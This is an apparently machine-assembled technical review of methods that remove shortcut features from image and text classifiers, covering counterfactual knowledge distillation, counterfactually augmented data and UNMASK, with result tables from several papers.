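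How far the counterfactuals go past the decision boundary also matters. In the 2023 version, Bender and colleagues continued each search until the classifier gave the new class a probability of 0.8, because training on examples right on the boundary would hardly move it. They note that going further can weaken the connection with the original picture. In the loan model, for example, the copy with income 5 and flag 1 has only a 0.62 probability of approval. To reach 0.8, the score must rise to ln 4 = 1.39, so the search would also have to raise the income to about 6.8. If officers lend to anyone with an income of 6 or more, they would approve this new copy, so the false counterfactual would become a true one.

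### Rat follicles and the first experiments

The method grew out of a problem in toxicology. Toxicologists test whether a chemical harms the development of egg cells by comparing the ovaries of female offspring of treated and untreated rats. They count the follicles, the structures in which egg cells mature, and distinguish between primordial and growing ones. Primordial follicles have a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, while growing follicles have more. Counting follicles by hand is slow and requires trained staff.

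Bender and colleagues started with a network that detected and classified follicles with high accuracy on test pictures. Heat maps showed that it wasn't using the cell layers as a pathologist would, but did not show what it was using instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on cut-out pictures of follicles and generated counterfactuals for it. These turned primordial follicles into growing ones by making them bigger. Growing follicles are larger on average, so size is a good shortcut.

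The researchers acted as the teacher themselves and ran three rounds with 100 counterfactuals each. Afterwards, the counterfactuals changed the granulosa cells instead of the size. This is encouraging, but the researchers had no unbiased test data for the follicles, so they could not report how much the accuracy had improved.

The experiments used face photographs from the CelebA collection, which the classifier had to sort into blond and not blond, with one of three shortcuts added: a copyright tag, a shift in brightness or a shift in colour. When the shortcut always agreed with the label in training, the uncorrected classifier's accuracy on balanced test pictures fell to as little as 50%, no better than guessing. An artificial teacher, a network with an accuracy of 91%, then judged 500 counterfactuals per round for at most 5 rounds, or 12 for the strongest correlation. Correction raised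 the classifier's accuracy substantially for all three shortcuts, bringing it closer to the teacher's. It also improved a classifier for bowel tissue that had relied on the strength of a stain.

The brightness shift can be hard to see in a picture, and Bender and colleagues admit that it isn't always obvious what a counterfactual has changed. Even so, a human teacher did about as well as the artificial one on pictures with this shortcut. This makes sense because the teacher only has to see that the hair has not changed colour. Adebayo and colleagues had found that people struggle to detect unknown shortcuts with feature attributions, especially subtle ones. But in CFKD, a person can help remove a shortcut without noticing it, if they can judge the right label.

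### Results on five datasets

In the 2025 experiments, Bender and colleagues generated the counterfactuals with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). Three of the four datasets were also used to test SCE: the squares, the faces in which a copyright tag correlates with smiling, and the Camelyon17 tissue images. The fourth uses a correlation that already exists in CelebA, where few of the blond people are men.

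The fifth dataset has 1,507 pictures of follicles:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A rule based only on size would classify 776 + 459 = 1,235 follicles correctly, or 82%. Its average group accuracy would be 50%, because it would misclassify every large primordial follicle and every small growing one.

For the other four datasets, the researchers used 1,000 pictures and set the correlation between shortcut and label to 0.96. If both are evenly split, they agree in 98% of pictures, so only about 20 of the 1,000 contradict the shortcut. The correlation is 0.8 in the loan data and about 0.62 based on the follicle counts. The planted shortcuts are therefore considerably stronger than the natural one.

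The table shows average group accuracy in per cent. GroupDRO and DFR train with more emphasis on neglected groups. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC suppress the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to a known shortcut. DiffAug adds images that a diffusion model has altered without regard to the classifier.

| Dataset | No correction | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
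|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on every dataset except Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC was 2.6 percentage points better. Its lead was wide on the squares and the smiling faces, but on blond hair it beat DFR by only 1.6 points, although Bender and colleagues describe its lead on all four other datasets as wide. The follicle result is the most relevant to practice, since nobody planted the shortcut. On that dataset, CFKD closed slightly more than half of the gap between the uncorrected classifier and a perfect score, and was 4.1 points ahead of RR-ClArC.

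After correction, the counterfactuals also changed different features. For the squares, they altered the square itself instead of the background. For the smiling faces, they changed the mouth instead of the tag. For blond hair, they changed the hair colour instead of adding or removing make-up.

The researchers also varied the number of pictures and the strength of the correlation for the squares and the smiling faces. CFKD already worked well with 1,000 pictures. DFR and RR-ClArC failed with few pictures and improved faster than CFKD as the number grew, but they remained less accurate. Their accuracy fell sharply as the correlation became stronger, while CFKD's remained very stable for the squares and fairly stable for the faces.

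CFKD improved classifiers even when the planted shortcut was not correlated with the label. Bender and colleagues take this to mean that CFKD also corrects for other, unknown shortcuts. A simpler explanation may be that the artificial teacher learned from additional data and its verdicts pass on some of what it learned. That could help a classifier trained on only 1,000 pictures, whether or not it uses a shortcut.

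The improvement was smaller for classifiers built on UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images. On Camelyon17, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2% for a simple classifier that used UNI's features, and from 67.9% to 70.6% when UNI was also fine-tuned. The network trained from scratch started lower, at 55.3%, but ended higher after correction, at 78.7%.

### Whether the teacher's answers matter

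Adding thousands of altered pictures might help a classifier regardless of how anyone judges them. To test this, Bender and colleagues corrected a classifier for the squares using four different teachers. This time they set the correlation to 0.6 and ran a single round.

The most accurate teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on data without the planted correlation. Another teacher was a person who saw each picture next to its counterfactual and chose whether to incorporate or discard it. A third was a program with a mask M that marks where the relevant feature is, with values of 1 and −1. It decides by the sign of

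Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| Mⱼ,

which shows whether more of the change lies inside the relevant region or outside it. The last teacher incorporated or discarded counterfactuals at random.

The oracle, the person and the mask all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. The random teacher reduced its accuracy to chance. In the loan model, for example, a random teacher will sometimes add the copy with income 8 to the training data with the label "refuse", which teaches the model to ignore income.

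Random answers add wrong labels as well as new pictures, so this test doesn't rule out that the pictures themselves help. DiffAug is a better comparison because it uses the same diffusion model as the counterfactual generator but doesn't steer the changes towards changing the classifier's prediction. It added 11.8 points for the smiling faces, 3.8 for the squares, and nothing on the other three datasets. Altered pictures alone therefore explain at most part of CFKD's improvement.

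The mask is convenient for experiments but works in fewer cases than a person's judgment. It works for the squares because the square and its background occupy separate regions, but it would help little with follicles, because changing their size affects the same region as changing the cells.

### How much depends on the generator

The choice of generator had a large effect on correction. Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three other generators that use diffusion models and measured the average group accuracy again:

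| Dataset | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE helped on all three datasets. ACE was practically as good on the smiling faces but had no effect on the other two. ACE and DiME both left the classifier for the squares at 51.1%. On Camelyon17, DiME and FastDiME made the classifier worse.

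These results are hard to predict from the usual measures of counterfactual quality. On tissue images, FastDiME had come close to SCE in its rate of confirmed flips and in how well its changes matched the dominant feature, but correction with its counterfactuals ended nearly 28 points lower than with SCE's. On the squares, FastDiME rarely changed the dominant feature in the earlier test, but correction with its counterfactuals still raised accuracy to 88.1%. Anyone choosing a generator for repair should therefore test the repaired classifier.

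The failures on the squares may also depend on the run. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment four times with each generator. It reports the gain, which is the percentage of the uncorrected model's shortfall from 100% average group accuracy that correction removes. SCE again did best, with a gain of 90.6%, but DiME, which had achieved nothing in 2025, reached 69.1%. ACE averaged 38.8% with a standard deviation just as large, which suggests that it worked in some runs and failed completely in others.

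### Who the teacher was

Most of the experiments used an oracle, which is the main limit on what they show. An oracle can judge thousands of counterfactuals and makes it possible to repeat an experiment exactly. But it needs training data without the shortcut, and as Bender and colleagues say, anyone who has such data should simply train the classifier on it instead of using CFKD.

Oracles also complicate the comparison with other methods. Bender and colleagues point out that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the rival methods received the correct group label for every picture. But only CFKD received verdicts from a network that had learned the task without the shortcut. The experiment shows how well CFKD works with a very good teacher, but not which method a laboratory should prefer if it has to pay experts either to judge counterfactuals or to label groups.

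In 2025, Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, the simplest dataset, with a correlation of 0.6. Anyone can see whether a square has become brighter, so this is weak evidence about how well pathologists would judge tissue. The human teacher in 2023 judged faces, which are more realistic, but hair colour is also easy to judge. For the follicles, the researchers did the judging themselves, and they already knew that the classifier relied on size. None of these experiments compared several independent experts or measured how often they disagree.

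The number of judgements could also be a problem. The hardest of the 2023 experiments had 12 rounds of 500 counterfactuals, which required 6,000 judgements. These would take about 17 hours at the rate in the EluciDebug experiment (about 360 an hour), or 109 hours at the rate in the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues (about 55 an hour). But 300 judgements were enough to visibly change the follicle classifier's counterfactuals.

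### Empty groups, several shortcuts and many classes

CFKD can work even if no training example contradicts the shortcut. Suppose the bank had approved 50 applicants, all with the flag, and refused 50, all without it. The bank would have no refused applicants with the flag to repeat or give more weight. But it could still take a refused applicant, change the flag to 1 and ask an officer for the right decision. The generator creates the new example and the officer labels it, so the past data doesn't have to contain one like it.

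Delzer and Bender note that the other correction methods in their comparison cannot be used in this situation. GroupDRO and DFR need examples from every group, while the ClArC methods need at least one class that contains pictures both with and without the shortcut. CFKD instead needs a generator that can produce a combination it may never have seen. In the 2023 experiments this worked for the copyright tag, even with a generator trained on the biased pictures. However, the tag's opacity varied continuously, which may have helped the generator learn to change the tag separately from the hair.

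In principle, SCE should be able to handle several shortcuts in the same data, because it can generate several counterfactuals for a picture, each changing a different feature. But it seldom finds more than one or two distinct counterfactuals per picture, so a third shortcut may only appear in a later round, after retraining has weakened the others. Balancing the groups directly would be harder, because each additional yes-or-no shortcut doubles the number of groups. Two classes and three shortcuts make 16 groups, some of which will probably be tiny.

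CFKD is harder to use with many classes. A counterfactual changes a picture from one class to another, so with K classes each picture has K − 1 possible target classes. For 1,000 pictures, two classes require 1,000 counterfactuals per round and ten classes require 9,000, all of which the teacher has to judge. Delzer and Bender warn that this could quickly become prohibitive. One could search only pairs of classes that seem likely to share a shortcut, but that requires suspecting shortcuts in advance, which CFKD is supposed to make unnecessary.

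### When one class is rare

Shortcuts can also arise because a class has too few examples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, explain this with a feature that has nothing to do with the class and is present in half of all pictures. If the rare class has n examples, the probability that they all have the same value of this feature is

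2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

If a binary feature is unrelated to the class and takes each value half the time, it has a 1/16 chance of having the same value in all five examples of a rare class. Among 1,000 such features, about 62 would therefore look like perfect signs of the rare class in those five examples. More examples of the common class can help expose these coincidences, because about half of those examples will have each value. But this doesn't work for a feature that hardly ever occurs in the common class, and severe class imbalance causes other problems in training.

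The formula explains the problem for very small classes better than for the experiments, which had 100 or 200 examples of the rare class. With 100 examples, a perfect coincidence of this kind is practically impossible. Real shortcuts are usually weaker correlations, or features that are unevenly distributed to begin with.

In a preliminary test, Hackstein and Bender built datasets from Camelyon17 in which the hospital feature was present in 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common one. The rare class had 100 examples. Average group accuracy first improved as they added examples of the common class, but it fell again when the common class was 30 times as large as the rare one.

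They then applied CFKD to classifiers for smiling, for sex and for tumours in tissue, with the hospital shortcut removed from the tissue images. The common class was up to 30 times as large as the rare one. An oracle trained on better data labelled counterfactuals for 1,000 images. In this version of CFKD, the classifier trains on all of them, true and false. The table compares the F1 scores in two of the settings. "Balanced batches" means the classifier sees both classes equally often during training. Focal loss is a common method that puts more weight on difficult examples.

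| Dataset | Rare examples | Common examples per rare one | Balanced batches | Focal loss | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100 | 10 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 89.6 |
| Sex | 100 | 10 | 80.1 | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Tissue | 100 | 10 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| Smiling | 200 | 30 | 87.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| Sex | 200 | 30 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| Tissue | 200 | 30 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 91.5 |

CFKD helped most when the rare class had only 100 examples. With 200 examples and the strongest imbalance, it was only slightly better than balanced batches on the face images and no better on the tissue images.

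Hackstein and Bender attribute the improvement to the removal of shortcuts, but it may also come from the added examples of the rare class. If the 1,000 pictures are a random sample and the common class is ten times as large as the rare one, about 909 of them belong to the common class. The generator tries to turn these into members of the rare class, and if it succeeds with half, the rare class gains over 450 examples, compared with the 100 it had before. Rerunning the experiment with only the false counterfactuals would help separate the two effects.

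### Faster generation and fewer judgements

SCE is slow because it runs a separate gradient search for each counterfactual. Bender and colleagues measured about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on a powerful graphics processor, or almost 14 hours for 1,000. Their October 2026 paper introduces a much faster generator, the Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE).

DiDAE uses a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers z. It also needs a dictionary of directions in the space of these lists, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept, such as hair colour. To make a counterfactual, it computes

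z′ = z + δv,

where v is one of the directions and δ is the size of the step. The step goes as far along the direction as the most extreme picture in a validation set. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into a picture. With no search, DiDAE produced 47.8 counterfactuals per second for the squares, or 1,000 in about 21 seconds. On tissue images it managed only 0.35 per second, which is still about 17 times as fast as SCE.

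The directions also reduce the teacher's work. Since all counterfactuals made with one direction are supposed to change the same concept, the teacher can look at a collection of them and judge the direction as a whole. For Q directions, M classifiers and J counterfactuals per direction, this takes Q judgements instead of Q × M × J. For example, with 5 directions, 3 classifiers and 200 counterfactuals per direction, the teacher makes 5 judgements instead of 3,000. In the 2023 paper, the teacher had already judged changes in groups, by drawing boxes around clusters of invalid ones on a two-dimensional map.

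Judging a whole direction is more like correcting an attribution than labelling a single case. One judgement covers many inputs and may be wrong for some of them.

The table shows the gain in per cent. The shortcut matched the label in 98% of the training pictures for the squares and blond hair, and in all of them for the tissue images. An oracle judged each counterfactual separately for the first two columns of results. The last column comes from a single run in which the researchers judged whole directions.

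| Dataset | SCE | DiDAE | DiDAE, whole directions judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 90.6 | 77.0 | 80.1 |
| Blond hair | 23.4 | 35.5 | 20.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 22.2 | 35.0 | – |

DiDAE was better than SCE for blond hair and worse for the squares. Its advantage on Camelyon17 is uncertain, because its gain had a standard deviation of 10 points over four runs and SCE was run only once. Judging whole directions did not reduce the gain for the squares, where the oracle's gain in the same run was 79.2%. For blond hair, it reduced the gain by about a third, from 32.7% to 20.9%. Bender and colleagues explain that the directions are less cleanly separated there, so a single judgement accepts or rejects a mixture of good and bad examples.

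The paper's claim that DiDAE repairs classifiers without group labels needs qualifying for blond hair, because the researchers built that dictionary from annotations of both hair colour and sex, and sex is the shortcut. These annotations already provide a good deal of information about the groups. A dictionary made without annotations did almost as well on the squares, with a gain of 78.2%, and the one for the tissue images didn't use annotations either.

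DiDAE can also search a large existing dictionary for the directions that a classifier uses. It changes pictures along each promising direction and counts how often the classifier's output flips. Bender and colleagues applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars, using a public dictionary with 6,144 directions. One of the highest-ranked directions showed a view along railway tracks. The paper's first author judged it to be a shortcut, and correction raised the average group accuracy only very slightly, from 96.4% to 97.2%. Before correction, the classifier had misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Getting that one freight car right would alone have raised the average by 0.9 points.

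A test with a planted shortcut gives stronger evidence. A classifier learned to tell fireboats from lifeboats using training pictures in which every fireboat had a water jet and no lifeboat did. DiDAE ranked the water jet first among the 6,144 directions without being given the shortcut in advance. After correction, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one.

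## Text: rewriting examples so that the label or the prediction changes

With text, people can make the altered copies themselves, because anyone who can judge a film review can also rewrite one. Edits that change the correct label show where the true boundary between the classes lies, while edits that change the model's output show where the model places that boundary.

Suppose a classifier adds up word weights and classifies a review as positive if the total is above 0. "Gripping" has a weight of +1, "dull" −1, "romance" +1.5, "horror" −1.5, and every other word 0.

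| Sentence | Correct label | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| This horror film has a dull plot | Negative | −2.5 | Negative |
| This horror film has a gripping plot | Positive | −0.5 | Negative |
| This romance has a dull plot | Negative | +0.5 | Positive |

Replacing "dull" with "gripping" changes the correct label, but the classifier still predicts negative. Replacing "horror" with "romance" changes the prediction even though the review is as negative as before, so this edit is a false counterfactual. Both edited sentences contradict the genre shortcut when given their correct labels, so both are useful training examples. A person can write the "gripping" version without seeing the classifier, but has to run it to learn that it misclassifies the "romance" version.

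### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rewrite film reviews from IMDb so that the opposite label fit, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Two workers rewrote each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers read all the rewrites, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review at random. This left 2,440 pairs of original and rewritten reviews, 1,707 of them for training. Training data with such rewrites added are called counterfactually augmented data.

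The workers swapped adjectives, but some also put "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and others changed a rating of 3 stars to 8. Two workers with the same review often changed different parts of it. The positions they edited overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by only 16.2% for the longest reviews.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, and of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

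| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The SVM trained only on original reviews did no better than guessing on the rewritten ones. It had learned to treat "horror" and "script" as negative and "romantic" and "my" as positive. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so in the combined data each tends to appear as often with one label as with the other and no longer predicts the label. Collecting more ordinary reviews helped much less, and even 19,000 of them raised the SVM's accuracy to only 60.9%. BERT had less of this problem even when trained only on original reviews.

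These tests somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits. BERT could tell rewritten reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, so the rewrites have a distinct style that a classifier could learn. Reviews from other sources are a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, and in 14 of the 15 comparisons, training on the augmented data worked better than training on the same number of original reviews. For example, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 85.1% with the augmented data and 80.0% with only original reviews.

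They repeated the exercise for natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs correctly classified 44.6% of the pairs with rewritten premises. When rewritten pairs made up most of the 8,300, its accuracy rose to 64.6%, higher than the 54.3% it reached with 500,000 original pairs. On ordinary pairs, its accuracy was slightly lower than with original data (73.5% against 77.8%).

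Rewriting is much slower than labelling. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to rewrite each review. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per rewrite, and the whole study cost $10,778.

### Dividing the work, and choosing what to rewrite

With Polyjuice, the generator by Wu and colleagues, a language model writes the edited sentences instead, and people label them, which is faster than writing them. Nobody chooses the label in advance, so an edit may or may not change the correct label. To correct a particular classifier, someone has to run that classifier on the edited sentences and select the useful ones.

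An edit is useful mainly when the current classifier gets the edited text wrong, and the usual way of choosing examples can miss such edits. Many systems, including CAIPI, ask people about inputs the classifier is uncertain about. In the word-weight example, the classifier is least certain about "This horror film has a gripping plot", which scores −0.5. Replacing "gripping" with "dull" lowers the score to −2.5, and the classifier already gets that sentence right. Starting instead from the confidently classified "This horror film has a dull plot" and replacing "dull" with "gripping" produces a sentence the classifier gets wrong. So even if uncertain examples are the best ones to label, they may be the worst ones to rewrite.

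### Why the edits should help in new settings

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the gains with a linear model. In a simple version of it, the sentiment y depends only on x₁, what the review says about the film's quality. The genre x₂ has no effect on y but shares a cause z with x₁:

x₁ = z + u₁,  x₂ = z + u₂,  y = x₁ + u₃,

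where z and the u's are independent and have variance 1. A linear regression that sees x₁ exactly gives it a weight of 1 and gives the genre 0. Now suppose the regression sees x₁ only with added measurement noise of variance s. The weights become

3 / (3 + 2s) for quality and s / (3 + 2s) for genre.

With s = 1 the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.2, and with s = 3 both are 0.33. Genre is now useful because it carries information about z, and therefore about quality, which the regression has only as a noisy measurement. A review isn't noisy in this sense, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of language has a similar effect.

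A person who rewrites a review to fit a given label sets x₁ without regard to z. Quality and genre are then no longer correlated, so genre gets a weight of 0 no matter how noisily x₁ is observed.

If this is right, the words that people edit should matter more in new settings than the words they leave alone. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing either the edited words or the unedited words in the training reviews with random words. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced every word in each set.

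| Replaced words | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that people edited | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All others | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

On IMDb, both replacements reduced performance by about the same amount. On Yelp, replacing the edited words reduced it far more than replacing the other words, which slightly improved the SVM.

The pattern did not appear when the researchers used words selected by a network's attention or gradients instead of words edited by people. They see this as support for human feedback. The result doesn't count against using attributions to find faults, because an attribution is supposed to show which words the classifier uses. If the classifier uses a shortcut, those words should differ from the ones a person would edit.

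Four programs that automatically flip a review's sentiment also did worse than people. On Amazon reviews, BERT reached 83.3% accuracy when trained with human rewrites and at most 78.4% with the programs' rewrites. It reached 80.0% with the same amount of original data. The programs date from 2017 to 2020, so these results are a poor guide to what current language models can write.

### When the edits cover too little

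Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. SNLI is the collection of sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had used for inference. Adding the rewritten pairs improved results on data from other sources, but adding a similar number of ordinary pairs worked just as well. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of word sequences in the training data. On some tests designed to catch shortcuts, the rewritten pairs made the classifier worse. If writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one, as they assume from earlier work, paying for edits as training data has no obvious value. They still recommend such edits for testing.

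*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. When editors leave a relevant feature unchanged, nothing in the edited data distinguishes it from a shortcut.

Suppose each film review contains four clues: the film's genre and what the review says about the acting, the plot and the ending. In the training data, each clue independently points to the correct label in 80% of reviews. In reviews from elsewhere, the genre is right only half the time. A naive Bayes classifier weights each clue by the logarithm of its odds of being right in the training data, ln(80 / 20) = 1.39, and adds up the weights for each label.

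Now an editor makes one copy of every review, reversing the label and what the review says about the plot. The remarks about the acting stay the same, so they match the label in 80% of the originals but only 20% of the copies. They therefore match in 50% of all the reviews, and their weight falls to ln 1 = 0. The weight of the genre also falls to 0. The table compares this with other ways of editing, assuming that the classifier breaks ties at random.

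| What the copies change | Weight of acting and ending (each) | Weight of plot | Weight of genre | Accuracy, familiar reviews | Accuracy, reviews from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 89.6% | 82.4% |
| Label and plot | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Label, acting, plot and ending | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Label and one of the three, in equal shares | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
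| Genre only, label kept | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 89.6% | 89.6% |

If the edits change only the plot, the classifier stops relying on the genre shortcut, but it also stops using the acting and the ending, and it does worse than one trained without edited copies. Editing different features in different copies prevents this, even if each copy changes only one. Joshi and He similarly prove that a linear model trained on augmented data can do worse than one trained on the original data if the edits cover too few of the features that matter.

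The last row of the table is the kind of copy that counterfactual knowledge distillation adds for images. A false counterfactual keeps its label, so the features that should determine the label still match it. Adding such copies can therefore work without editors covering every relevant feature, but the generator has to find that genre affects the prediction.

### What Joshi and He found in real data

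To test whether real edits have this problem, Joshi and He sorted the rewritten inference pairs by kind of edit and trained separate classifiers on each kind. The classifiers were based on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining. Each was trained on 700 original pairs and their 700 edits, and a baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on different kinds of edit.

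| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions helped with other insertions but lowered the score on negations by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases, a much broader category, generalized better to other kinds of edit. The effect was weaker for question answering, where a classifier trained with replaced words beat the baseline on all five kinds of edit in the test. Training on a narrow kind of edit can therefore hurt performance on other kinds, but it doesn't always.

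Joshi and He then increased the number of edit types while keeping the number of examples at 1,400. Accuracy rose on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from more varied sources. But collecting more edits under the same instructions did not seem to add variety fast enough. The edited inference data were better than ordinary data up to about 2,000 examples but worse beyond that, presumably because ordinary data kept adding new features. Pretraining also mattered, as the edits made practically no difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%.

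The edits even strengthened a known shortcut, the link between negation and contradiction. In ordinary inference data, hypotheses with words like "not" tend to contradict the premise, because people who have to write a contradiction often just negate something. Editors did the same. On test pairs that break this link, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% in one collection and from 63.3% to 55.7% in another.

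The positive and negative results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kaushik and colleagues' gains on data from other sources were in sentiment analysis. For inference, their first paper tested mainly on pairs from the same editing project, while the negative results come from tests on new sources. An editor also has far more places to make changes in a long film review than in an eight-word hypothesis. The evidence supports using label-changing edits when training data are scarce and the edits are varied, but gives little reason to expect them to beat a larger set of ordinary examples.

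None of these editors had seen what the classifier was doing, so they made the changes that seemed natural, which may have had little to do with its faults. Someone correcting a particular classifier could first find out which features it relies on and then ask for edits that target those features.

### Edits written by language models

Machine-written edits began to compete with human ones a few years later. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier edits were simple because they had to be minimal. Their generator steers a language model towards the opposite sentiment while keeping some of the original content, so it can rephrase whole passages. In some settings, its reviews were better training data than human rewrites. This fits the finding that variety matters, but looser edits are less useful as explanations.

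Adding more edited examples doesn't always improve accuracy. *CREST* (2023), which describes another generator for film reviews, reports that adding valid machine edits equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every outside dataset, and by more than human edits did. At 85%, accuracy on the outside datasets began to fall, but it rose again when every training review had an edited copy.

More recent work uses large language models both to write the edits and to check them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) mentions a 2025 method by Jaimes that finds suspicious word pairs from their frequencies and has a language model rewrite premises so that the label changes. UNMASK itself keeps the label and removes the suspected shortcut, so its edits test what the classifier relies on.

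### How UNMASK finds and screens shortcuts

UNMASK looks for superficial patterns in the training data without being given a list of them in advance. It shows GPT-4o, a large language model, batches of 40 training examples without their labels and asks for up to five such patterns per batch. For each pattern, GPT-4o writes a description and a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. One program checks whether more than half of the words in the shorter sentence also occur in the other. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares each program with its description, and GPT-4o repairs the programs that don't match.

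The programs are useful because they can run on the whole dataset and always give the same answer. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked Qwen3-32B directly whether a pattern was present, it was right 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% for patterns that combine several conditions.

UNMASK then computes an odds ratio for each pattern and label, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the earlier loan data, the odds ratio for the postcode flag and approval is (45 / 5) / (5 / 45) = 81. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and the association is statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. It must then pass again on examples that UNMASK set aside. The system drops patterns that are too common or predict the label poorly, merges those that usually occur together, and keeps the ten with the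 best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

For 5,000 inference pairs from MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates left 395, checking the programs left 301, and removing duplicates again left 172, from which UNMASK selected ten. The ten include several versions of word overlap, which is associated with entailment, and negation, which is associated with contradiction. Researchers had already documented both shortcuts, so finding them again is reassuring.

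### Testing the suspects with edits

A model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in the data as a shortcut. UNMASK therefore first checks the classifier's predictions on examples that have the pattern but a different correct label, such as hypotheses with "not" that don't contradict the premise. If the classifier predicts "contradiction" more often for these than for examples without the pattern, UNMASK applies its main test to the pattern.

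In this test, GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the label stays the same. The one-line program checks that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told what the label should be, and if it disagrees, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For a pattern associated with label y, UNMASK then computes the average of

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text),

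where p is the classifier's probability. It counts the pattern as a shortcut of the model if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a significance test rules out chance.

Unlike a counterfactual, such an edit doesn't have to change the predicted label. If a classifier's certainty drops from 99% to 80%, the drop shows that it relies on the pattern to some extent. A gradient can show similar reliance, but without anyone changing the text.

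The table shows some of the patterns for inference, with the average change in BERT's probability in percentage points.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Change for BERT | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
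| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

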